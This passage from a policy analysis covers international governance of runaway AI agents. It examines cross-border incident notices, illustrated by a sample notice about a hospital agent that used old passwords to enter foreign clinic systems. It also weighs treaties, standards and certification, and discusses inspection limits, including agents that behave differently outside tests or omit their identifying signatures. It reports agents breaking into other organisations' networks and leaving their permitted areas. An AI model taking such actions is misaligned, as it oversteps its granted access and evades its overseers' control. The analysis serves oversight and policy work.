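By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen talks therefore added an understanding about military decisions, but apparently didn't settle what would trigger use of the channel, who would operate it or how quickly each side would have to respond. The military understanding makes warnings more valuable, because a general who has to approve a response to a cyberattack will decide better if he knows that the attacker may be a runaway agent. For such a warning to reach him, the AI and military channels would need to pass messages to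 each other. The two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, but neither government has published anything that links the two channels.

### A one-page notice

Countries could base the contents of a notice on an existing format. In *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), the OECD proposes 29 items for describing an incident, only seven of them mandatory. The items include the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system. Using the same items makes reports from different countries easier to compare, and each country can keep its own laws on who must report.

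The OECD framework is better suited to studying incidents than to responding to an emergency. An official who has just learned that an agent is loose in another country cannot fill in all 29 items and does not need to. The first notice could contain only the facts that help the other country act, and the rest could follow in the OECD's format. China is not an OECD member, so it would have to adopt the format separately.

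Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an agent's work may run on several machines whose clocks may disagree. If one log is seven minutes fast, an investigator could conclude that the agent entered a clinic before it found the password. Notices should therefore use one standard time and mention any clock the sender does not trust.

In the sample below, the hospital's scheduling agent has logged in to clinic systems in a second country. The countries and details are invented.

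| Field | First notice, A-2027-014 |
|---|---|
| Status | Real event, not a drill |
| From | Duty officer, AI incident contact point, Country A. Telephone answered at all hours |
| To | AI incident contact point, Country B |
| Sent | 9 March 2027, 14:10 UTC |
| What happened | Between 02:15 and 05:40 UTC today, a hospital's scheduling agent logged in to the booking systems of three clinics in Country B. It used passwords from old emails and moved 14 appointments. |
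| Instructions | The hospital did not tell the agent to enter the clinics. Country A has found no sign that an outsider directed it. Confidence: moderate. |
| Is it still active? | The hospital noticed the logins at 09:05 and stopped the agent at 09:30. Country A does not know whether the agent left any program running at the clinics. |
| Other copies | The provider supplies the same version to 40 hospitals, six of them in Country B. It is checking their logs. |
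| How to recognise it | Agent identifier and network addresses follow by secure message. |
| What Country A asks | Tell the clinics now. Cancel the listed passwords, check the 14 patients' appointments, and keep all logs for 90 days. |
| What Country A does not know | Whether the agent entered other clinics, and why it began using old passwords |
| Who may see this | Officials, the three clinics and their security staff. Please do not publish names. |
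| Next update | 10 March, 14:00 UTC, or at once if the agent reappears |

The entry about instructions matters most for diplomacy, because Country A uses it to deny intent. Country B cannot check the denial at first, so Country A also gives a confidence level in the notice and asks the clinics to keep evidence that could later disprove the denial. The entry about other copies may do more to prevent harm, because six hospitals in Country B may be running an agent that behaves the same way, even though moving fourteen appointments did little harm in itself.

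Country B should confirm receipt within an hour, pass the warning to the clinics, and report what it finds. It should not ban every agent from Country A before it knows whether the others share the fault. If governments respond to a warning about one agent with broad bans, as many did with travel bans when South Africa reported Omicron, the next country to find a fault may not report it.

### What a government knows when it sends a warning

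A government can warn others only about events it knows of. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined whether countries outside the US and China would learn of such events. They use "middle powers" to mean jurisdictions that have no company training frontier models but matter as markets or rule-makers. They read the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty of these, including the EU, and recorded which rules existed and which were missing.

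The working paper found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions it mapped have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. If an AI agent caused an incident in two of the twenty, chosen at random, there would be only about a 35% chance that both had some reporting duty (66 of 190 possible pairs). Even that figure may overstate how much reporting is required, since only 22% of all the provisions in the mapping are in binding law. The data are from July 2026, and some of these jurisdictions are still drafting rules.

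The existing duties mostly come from older regimes, so they apply to firms that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. Each duty requires a single actor to report on its own system. In the sample case, the hospital would report its agent and a clinic might report a stolen password, but nobody would have to report that the two events were connected. If the agent had entered one clinic in each of ten countries, every country might have judged its own case too minor to pass on. Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and others showing that the EU and California also lack a way to count related incidents together when each is below the threshold.

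In 2026, The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit where one of the mapping's authors is based, argued for infrastructure to handle incidents across borders. The mapping supports this. At a minimum, countries would need a directory of contacts who can be reached at all hours, a common format for notices, and someone to compare notices from different countries. The first two would cost little and give nobody power over anyone else. The third is harder because the person comparing notices would see several countries' secrets.

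The current US government might object even to a directory and a form, although these are far more limited than global regulation and it has already accepted a channel with its main rival. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump rejected global regulation of AI again in November, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

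A further problem is that the government of the country where an agent originates may learn of an incident after the victim does. Suppose the victim of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had been a foreign company. The agents broke in on 11 July, and OpenAI discovered them in its own network on 19 July. If OpenAI had taken 72 hours to tell the US government, and the government had taken another 24 to send a notice, the notice would have arrived on 23 July. A foreign victim that detected the intrusion as quickly as Hugging Face did, between 13 and 15 July, would by then have known for at least eight days.

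The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings. The victim's government could describe the intruder and ask whether it belongs to anyone in the other country. That country would have 24 hours to send a first reply, as in the health regulations, and could ask its main AI companies to search their logs. The first reply might well be "not known", but a company that receives a specific description is much more likely to find its own agent than one waiting for an alarm.

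Schwab and colleagues also cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will be possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if it builds on existing institutions. Chernobyl fits this view, since no binding convention existed before the accident. But negotiators had earlier IAEA guidelines to work from. Officials could similarly write and test an AI incident notice now, even if their governments are not ready to make it compulsory.

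### Secrecy and the risk of being misunderstood

Governments have good reasons to dislike sending these notices. A description of how an agent broke in could help others repeat the attack before anyone fixes the weakness. It could also reveal what an unreleased model can do. In July, OpenAI's agents ran partly on an internal prototype, and a notice that named it and listed its successes would have been valuable to a rival's intelligence service.

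Failing to warn other countries is also dangerous. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agent had broken in. If the victim had been a Chinese military laboratory and investigators had traced the agent to American servers, they would have had good reason to suspect the US government.

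Suppose the other country has a chance *q* of noticing the event for itself. It mistakes the event for an attack with probability $m_0$ if it hears nothing, and $m_1$ if it gets a notice. A mistake would cost the sender *D*, and the secrets in the notice are worth *c*. Looking only at its own interests, the sender gains from a notice when

$$q\,(m_0 - m_1)\,D > c$$

Suppose a notice cuts the chance of a mistake from 4% to 1%, a mistake would cost $5 billion, and the secrets the notice reveals are worth $20 million. If the other country is 80% likely to detect the agent, the notice is worth $120 million to the sender. If it is only 5% likely to detect the agent, the notice is worth $7.5 million, less than the secrets, and the sender is better off not sending it.

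The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a serious problem. A government has the least reason to warn of an intrusion that the victim would never find, such as one in which an agent leaves hidden code in a water company's computers, yet that victim needs the warning most. Governments would send such warnings only if they valued receiving them in return or had accepted a duty to send them.

Senders can lower *c* by leaving out details. The sample notice describes what the agent did and which passwords to cancel, but it does not name the model or explain how the agent found the emails. For an unreleased model, the description "a system under internal test" would be enough. The receiver can cancel the passwords at once and get the explanation after the sender has fixed the fault. Some intrusions will be harder to describe safely, because the signs that identify the agent also show how it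 works.

A notice may also be false. A government could attack another country's network and then blame a runaway agent. A notice is more believable if it arrives before the victim has detected anything, because a government that wanted to keep a successful attack secret would be unlikely to announce it. If it arrives after the victim has complained, the receiver should be more suspicious and ask for logs.

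Rivals have accepted this kind of exposure before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Both kept their weapons extremely secret, but each feared a misunderstanding more than admitting an accident. The precedent is encouraging but not close, because intrusions by AI agents can be much more common than nuclear explosions and much easier to hide. It supports starting with the intrusions most likely to look like an act of war, such as those into military networks or power grids, and leaving cases like the clinics to ordinary exchanges between regulators.

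The scholar quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and recommends narrower work, including joint or parallel exercises in which both sides rehearse an AI incident. A rehearsal would quickly show whether anyone answers a warning, without revealing real weaknesses. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original Washington-Moscow hotline was a pair of teleprinters, and its operators sent each other test messages every hour.

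## Choosing between treaties, standards, certification and international bodies

It makes sense to decide what an international instrument has to do before choosing one. Countries can use incident notices to warn each other that an AI agent has escaped, but they also need rules that make escapes less likely and a way to find out who is ignoring those rules. A technical standard can describe an agent's log in detail without obliging anyone to keep one, while a treaty can oblige every member to keep a log without specifying what it must contain.

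### From functions to institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that countries might want to carry out together and outlines four institutions to perform them. The table groups most of these functions under five broader headings.

| Function | What countries would gain | Institution that Ho and colleagues sketch | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
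|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on facts | A shared account of what AI can do and has done | Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's scientific panel |
| Set rules | Common minimum requirements | Advanced AI Governance Organization | A European treaty; technical standards |
| Check compliance | Evidence that others follow the rules | The same organisation, possibly | Hardly anything |
| Enforce | A cost for breaking the rules | None; countries would restrict access to markets or chips | EU law; export controls on chips |
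| Share benefits | Access to AI for countries that cannot build it | Frontier AI Collaborative | A new organisation founded in Shanghai, in its stated aims |

The fourth proposed institution, an AI Safety Project, would bring researchers together to work on safety. It could struggle to get access to companies' models, and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. The Collaborative has a harder problem, because a general-purpose model that helps hospitals in a poor country may also help someone attack those hospitals.

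LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from a legal research institute, sorts 49 proposals into seven models. These largely overlap with the functions above, but Ho's scheme has no separate category for stabilisation and emergency response. The review also points out that countries have alternatives to founding a new body. They can apply their own laws to foreigners, rely on existing international law, or give existing organisations new work.

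Some existing international law already applies to escaped agents. According to *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021), a country must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries from its territory, and must notify those affected if harm occurs. If it has taken that care, it is not responsible for a private company's accident. But nobody has defined reasonable care for AI agents, so even a voluntary standard could have legal effects, because courts could measure a government's conduct against it.

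### What the existing instruments have produced

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce the risks. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and binds only countries that ratify it. The parties report on their own compliance to a joint conference, which has no inspectors.

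The treaty's main weakness is that it leaves so much to each government. Members must apply it to public authorities but may use other measures for private companies. It excludes national defence and exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, so lawyers could have argued over this exemption much as they now do over the one in the EU's AI Act.

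Technical standards are far more specific. Engineers and companies write many of them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible for it and how to assess risks. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for managing AI, but a process may still produce bad decisions, as OpenAI's did in June 2026.

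In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) identify two common ways certification can fail. A company may display the certificate without changing much in practice, or the programme may not achieve its goal. They recommend building certificates around requirements that stay useful as AI changes, such as ethics training for developers. They also recommend revising the technical requirements to keep up with those changes. For agents, a requirement to practise emergency stops would probably stay useful longer than a list of forbidden commands.

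Standards may also be the easiest instrument for rivals to share. Von Ingersleben, cited in LawAI's review, found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026. But standards can contain political choices, such as how long to keep a patient's data in a log. Chesterman argues in *We, the Robots?* that companies' standards are most legitimate and effective when publicly accountable institutions endorse them.

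National AI safety and security institutes study and test advanced models for their governments. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes them as perhaps the first approach to AI governance that several governments adopted in a similar form. The UK's institute had a budget of £100 million until 2030. Ten members, including the EU, the US, Japan and Kenya but not China, founded an international network of institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

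The network published a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025. Its members tried the same kinds of test in different languages and settings, mainly to learn how to test agents reliably rather than to rank models. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on automated evaluations. This work is useful because two countries cannot accept each other's test results until they agree on what counts as a pass. But most institutes have no regulatory powers and depend on companies for access, so the network can recommend a test but cannot make a company take it.

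The UN has broader membership and even less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, reports in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that the panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and that the first Dialogue took place in Geneva. The panel's report is dated 1 July, ten days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face.

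Ho and colleagues had warned that such a panel would have little research to summarise. The UN's climate panel, the usual model for such bodies, involved 234 scientists in a recent assessment and drew on 14,000 papers. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI agents, and the UN's experts cannot require them to share it. The experts can still establish which claims the public evidence supports, which would especially help governments with few specialists of their own.

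Also in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe and fair AI development. It could give countries outside the institute network a place to cooperate, but it could also lead to two sets of tests and standards, one centred on Washington and its allies and the other on Beijing.

A jurisdiction with a large market can regulate foreign companies without waiting for any of these bodies. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market, and some whose systems' output is used there. The EU's data protection law is a strong precedent. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that it influenced companies' policies and national laws in at least 120 countries. The EU's AI Office used the AI Act's reach in 2026 when it questioned OpenAI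 and Anthropic about their escaped agents.

Making market access conditional on following a country's rules is the quickest way to bind a foreign company, but the people it affects elsewhere have no vote on those rules. It works only if the company wants to stay in the market, and a regulator normally needs the host country's help to inspect premises abroad. Countries that are large suppliers of AI have a similar power. The US order of June 2026 was aimed at foreign users of two Anthropic models but cut off everyone.

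The largest gap is in checking compliance. The World Internet Conference compared the readiness of 24 countries and found that most had better institutions than means of verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study used only public information, so it may underrate countries that publish little, but other countries could not rely on unpublished arrangements.

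### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager and colleagues propose to fill this gap by certifying countries instead of companies. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. Countries found an International AI Organization and agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. In one version, its regulator licenses the training and release of powerful models, the companies that train them, and large data centres.
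3. The organisation's auditors examine each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, then decide whether to certify it.
4. Certified countries refuse AI products whose supply chains include uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
5. In the strictest version, a country must apply these trade restrictions itself to remain certified.

The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines but does not ground aircraft. Member countries enforce its standards. The United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO standards, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards.

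Trade gives countries a reason to join. Suppose a country sells AI products worth *E* a year, spread evenly around the world, and certified countries make up a share *m* of the market. If meeting the standards costs *c* a year, joining pays when

$$mE > c$$

A country with exports of $5 billion, for which joining costs $1 billion, gains from joining once certified countries have more than 20% of the market. At 25%, staying out would cost it $1.25 billion in lost sales. If another member with 10% of the market then left, that loss would fall to $750 million, less than the cost of membership, and the country would do better to leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that one important departure could set off a cascade.

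The fifth step is clever because governments often avoid punishing a country that breaks an agreement, hoping that others will do it instead. Under this scheme the restrictions apply automatically, and a government would have to act to avoid them. Some evidence supports this approach. Trager and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others, who found that most treaties had failed to achieve their intended effects and that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. However, treaties about trade may be easier to enforce than treaties about software.

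The import ban would work best against known services, such as a scheduling agent that a foreign company sells to hospitals, and badly against AI hidden in a supply chain. A customs officer who opens a crate of medical devices cannot see which coding agent wrote their software, and that agent might have done the work through a server in a third country. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to handle software.

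International auditors would need to see fewer trade secrets under this scheme, because national regulators would deal with their own companies. It would also let a small country ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it. ICAO already gives this kind of help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

### An atomic agency for AI

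In spring 2023, three leaders of OpenAI proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most capable AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, had developed a version of this proposal in 2021.

Chesterman's plan begins with a bargain like the nuclear one, in which countries without nuclear weapons got help with peaceful nuclear technology and promised not to build the bomb. Under his plan, leading countries such as the United States and China would share the benefits of AI, and in return countries would accept limits on its dangerous uses.

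These limits, or "red lines", would forbid weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, AI that people might be unable to control or contain, and the use of any AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would also develop safety standards, collect information that helps identify the source of rogue systems, and coordinate the response to emergencies. A board of selected member countries would supervise it throughout the year, as the IAEA's board does, because a yearly meeting of all members is too infrequent.

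The IAEA has a budget of about $700 million and 2,500 staff. Chesterman considers this small, although the EU's AI Office had only about a twentieth as many staff in late 2025. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) says the IAEA's inspections have been extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and that the agency helped reverse most of the violations it found, though not North Korea's. It also stresses that fear of nuclear war after Hiroshima and Nagasaki was a main reason for founding the agency. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and governments disagree about how likely one is.

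The bargain is harder to make for AI. Countries that already have nuclear weapons share an interest in keeping others from getting them, but Trager and colleagues doubt that the leading AI countries' interests align as closely. These countries also have less to offer, because anyone can download a capable model. If they offered much better models, they might spread the abilities the agency was supposed to limit.

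The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish anyone and in extreme cases depends on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a decision. An AI agency with the same arrangement could act against a small country but not against the two countries whose companies build the most powerful models.

### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, compare the amount with a country's records and take samples that may reveal secret enrichment. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, explains that these safeguards give confidence that nobody has diverted the material to weapons. An AI model, by contrast, is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted files at the data centre would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at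 one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive and takes about two and a quarter hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Unexpected behaviour leaves even less to find, because it may not exist until an agent meets the right circumstances.

| What inspectors examine | What they could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | How much computing power a company has, and whether it declared all of it | Anything about how a model behaves |
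| Records of a training run | Whether the run used the declared chips | Bad habits the model learned during it |
| A model under test | How often it misbehaves on the chosen tasks | Rare failures, and behaviour it shows only outside tests |
| Agents' logs | What an agent did | Actions that the log left out |
| A national regulator | Its powers, staff and speed of response | Problems that the regulator missed |

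Ho and colleagues order the options by how intrusive they are. Countries can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body can examine national regulators, as in aviation, or send inspectors to data centres, roughly as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. It is harder to get countries to agree to inspections that reveal more.

The work of Trager's auditors would fall mostly in the last row of the table. In June 2026, they could have found the gaps in US federal law on reporting and stopping agents from public documents, without access to trade secrets. Those gaps would have been a good reason to withhold a certificate, but the documents would not have revealed the message board inside OpenAI. To learn more about a company's internal monitoring, auditors could ask a regulator to run an unannounced drill in which a harmless test agent leaves its permitted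 area, and time how long the company takes to notice and report it.

To enforce the red line against uncontrollable AI, Chesterman's inspectors would have to prove that a model would stay under control in situations nobody had tried. No number of passed tests can prove this. A ban on training above a certain amount of computing power would be easier to enforce, but it would prohibit large models, some of which may be safe.

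The traceability rule is a better candidate because inspectors could test it directly. Chesterman compares it to the transponders that identify aircraft. Inspectors could send agents with and without a valid digital signature to a sample of online services and see which services admit the agents without one. The signature should come from the infrastructure an agent runs on, because an agent that can steal a password might also omit its own signature. If an agent evaded the rule, someone would have to identify its operator from other evidence, which Chesterman says may be impossible.

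Computing power is the best physical thing to monitor, and Trager and colleagues suggest a register of individually numbered advanced chips. Without a register, an inspectorate that visited 20 of a country's 200 data centres at random would have a 10% chance of visiting the one with a secret training run. But tracking chips will become less useful. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, which thousands of organisations could afford. Running a finished agent also takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous copy might run on chips that aren't on the register.

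Most of these checks would also leave out military AI. The AI Act excludes systems made only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Schwab and colleagues found similar exclusions in many other jurisdictions. They add that many military rules are secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. Trager's scheme covers only civilian AI because its designers expect military agreements to take longer. Chesterman's scheme centres on autonomous weapons, which makes it more ambitious but less likely to win support from countries building them.

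### One central body or many

Governments could give all this work to one organisation or divide it among many. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) examines this choice using the history of other international regimes. With a central body, small countries would not have to send delegates to many separate meetings, and companies could not choose the most lenient forum. The body could also compare reports from every country. But a large organisation tends to be slow, strict rules discourage countries from joining, and a badly designed body could be difficult to replace.

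Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that a single agency could handle the range of problems AI causes, or manage the conflicting values of the UN's members. Michael Veale, a law scholar interviewed in Hendrix (2023), *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, says that many risks arise when organisations insert AI into ordinary work, and he is not sure that an international agency could ever know enough about the details. For example, an official in Geneva would have trouble judging whether a hospital gave its scheduling agent too many permissions.

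Chesterman thinks looser arrangements lack both the authority and the worldwide membership that the problem requires. Robert Gorwa, interviewed alongside Veale, warns that competing frameworks can hinder regulation, because companies can cite a voluntary scheme as a reason not to pass a law. The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless expects many institutions with overlapping roles, and events since 2024 have confirmed this.

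LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, make a more theoretical case for spreading the work out. They see AI and the societies that use it as a complex adaptive system, in which many parts react to one another and produce results nobody planned. Such systems can change suddenly, so a plan fixed in advance will probably go wrong. They want institutions that can expand quickly after a surprise, track risks locally and globally, act across borders, keep power from becoming too concentrated, and improve their scientific abilities as fast as AI advances.

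They see promise in a Global AI Observatory, proposed by Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen. It would assess risks, keep a database of incidents and identify warning signs that a danger had become unacceptable. It could have a network of regional offices instead of one headquarters. An office in Kenya, for example, might notice a problem with agents in mobile banking before anyone in Europe did.

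The argument for several watchers is sound as long as they have different evidence. If each of three offices has a 30% chance of missing a warning, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

or just under 3%. If all three rely on the same company's report, they will tend to miss the warning together, and the chance stays close to 30%. Adding offices is therefore less useful than giving them separate sources, such as local complaints and their own tests.

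The observatory does not fully provide what LaForge and colleagues ask for, which is authority that national borders do not impede. It only collects and publishes information, so someone else would have to stop an agent. Spreading that power among many regulators is also risky, because twenty of them might read the same alarming report and all suspend the same hospital agent on the same morning. Trading firms' separate safeguards worsened the 2010 flash crash in a similar way.

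A mixed arrangement seems best. Countries need to share one system for matters such as the format of an agent's identifier, because two good systems that don't work together are worse than one adequate system. Testing benefits from having different examiners, since they make different mistakes. Each country should keep its own power to stop an agent and agree with the others on who acts first.

### Three countries and one set of agents

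Suppose three neighbouring countries want common rules for agents that book appointments and order medicines across their borders. Country A requires a licence before anyone sells such an agent. Country B requires no licence but makes companies pay for the damage their agents do. Country C, home to the largest provider, has only voluntary guidelines. All three want every agent to carry an identifier, every company to keep logs for six months, and providers to stop an agent within an hour of a foreign regulator's request.

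The criteria that Bostrom and colleagues propose include speed but not legitimacy. The table compares three instruments on speed, legitimacy, reach and verifiability. The times are rough guesses.

| | Treaty | Technical standard | Certification with trade restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About five years | One to two years | Two to three years, once standards exist |
| Reach | All agents in the three countries, apart from any exemptions | Any company in the world that chooses to adopt it | Providers in any country that wants to sell to members |
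| Verifiability | Poor, unless the treaty creates inspectors | Good for identifiers and log formats, which software can check | Fair: auditors can check regulators but see little of the agents |
| Legitimacy | High, since three parliaments approve it | Low if companies write it alone | Moderate: parliaments pass the laws, but C is under pressure to agree |

Suppose an agent from C's provider uses an old password to enter a pharmacy's system in A and changes its orders. With only a standard, the pharmacy could use the identifier to learn within minutes whom to call, but the provider could refuse to stop the agent. Under certification, C's regulator would need the power to order the agent stopped. If it failed to use that power, A could suspend C's certificate, though this might take weeks and deprive A's hospitals of agents they rely on. A treaty could oblige C to stop the agent and hand over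 the logs, but only if all three countries had ratified it.

The three countries should start with the standard, because it is quick and they can make it binding without adopting the same law. Country A could make compliance a condition of its licences. Country B could let courts treat a missing identifier or log as evidence of negligence. Country C could buy only compliant agents for its public hospitals, which would give its largest provider a good reason to comply. Public officials and patients' groups should help write the standard, so that companies do not decide on their own how long to keep medical data.

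The countries could then audit one another's regulators, with a certificate that covers only health agents. If C failed an audit, A and B could suspend purchases of those agents without stopping the rest of their trade with C. They would still want a treaty to create a duty to stop an agent at another country's request and a lawful way to send logs with patients' names across the border, because the other instruments cannot provide either. A treaty limited to these two subjects should take less time to negotiate than one that covered everything.

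If C refused to take part, A and B could apply their own laws to C's provider. This would probably work if A and B bought 40% of the provider's agents. If they bought only 2%, the provider might leave their markets, and they would need more countries to join them.
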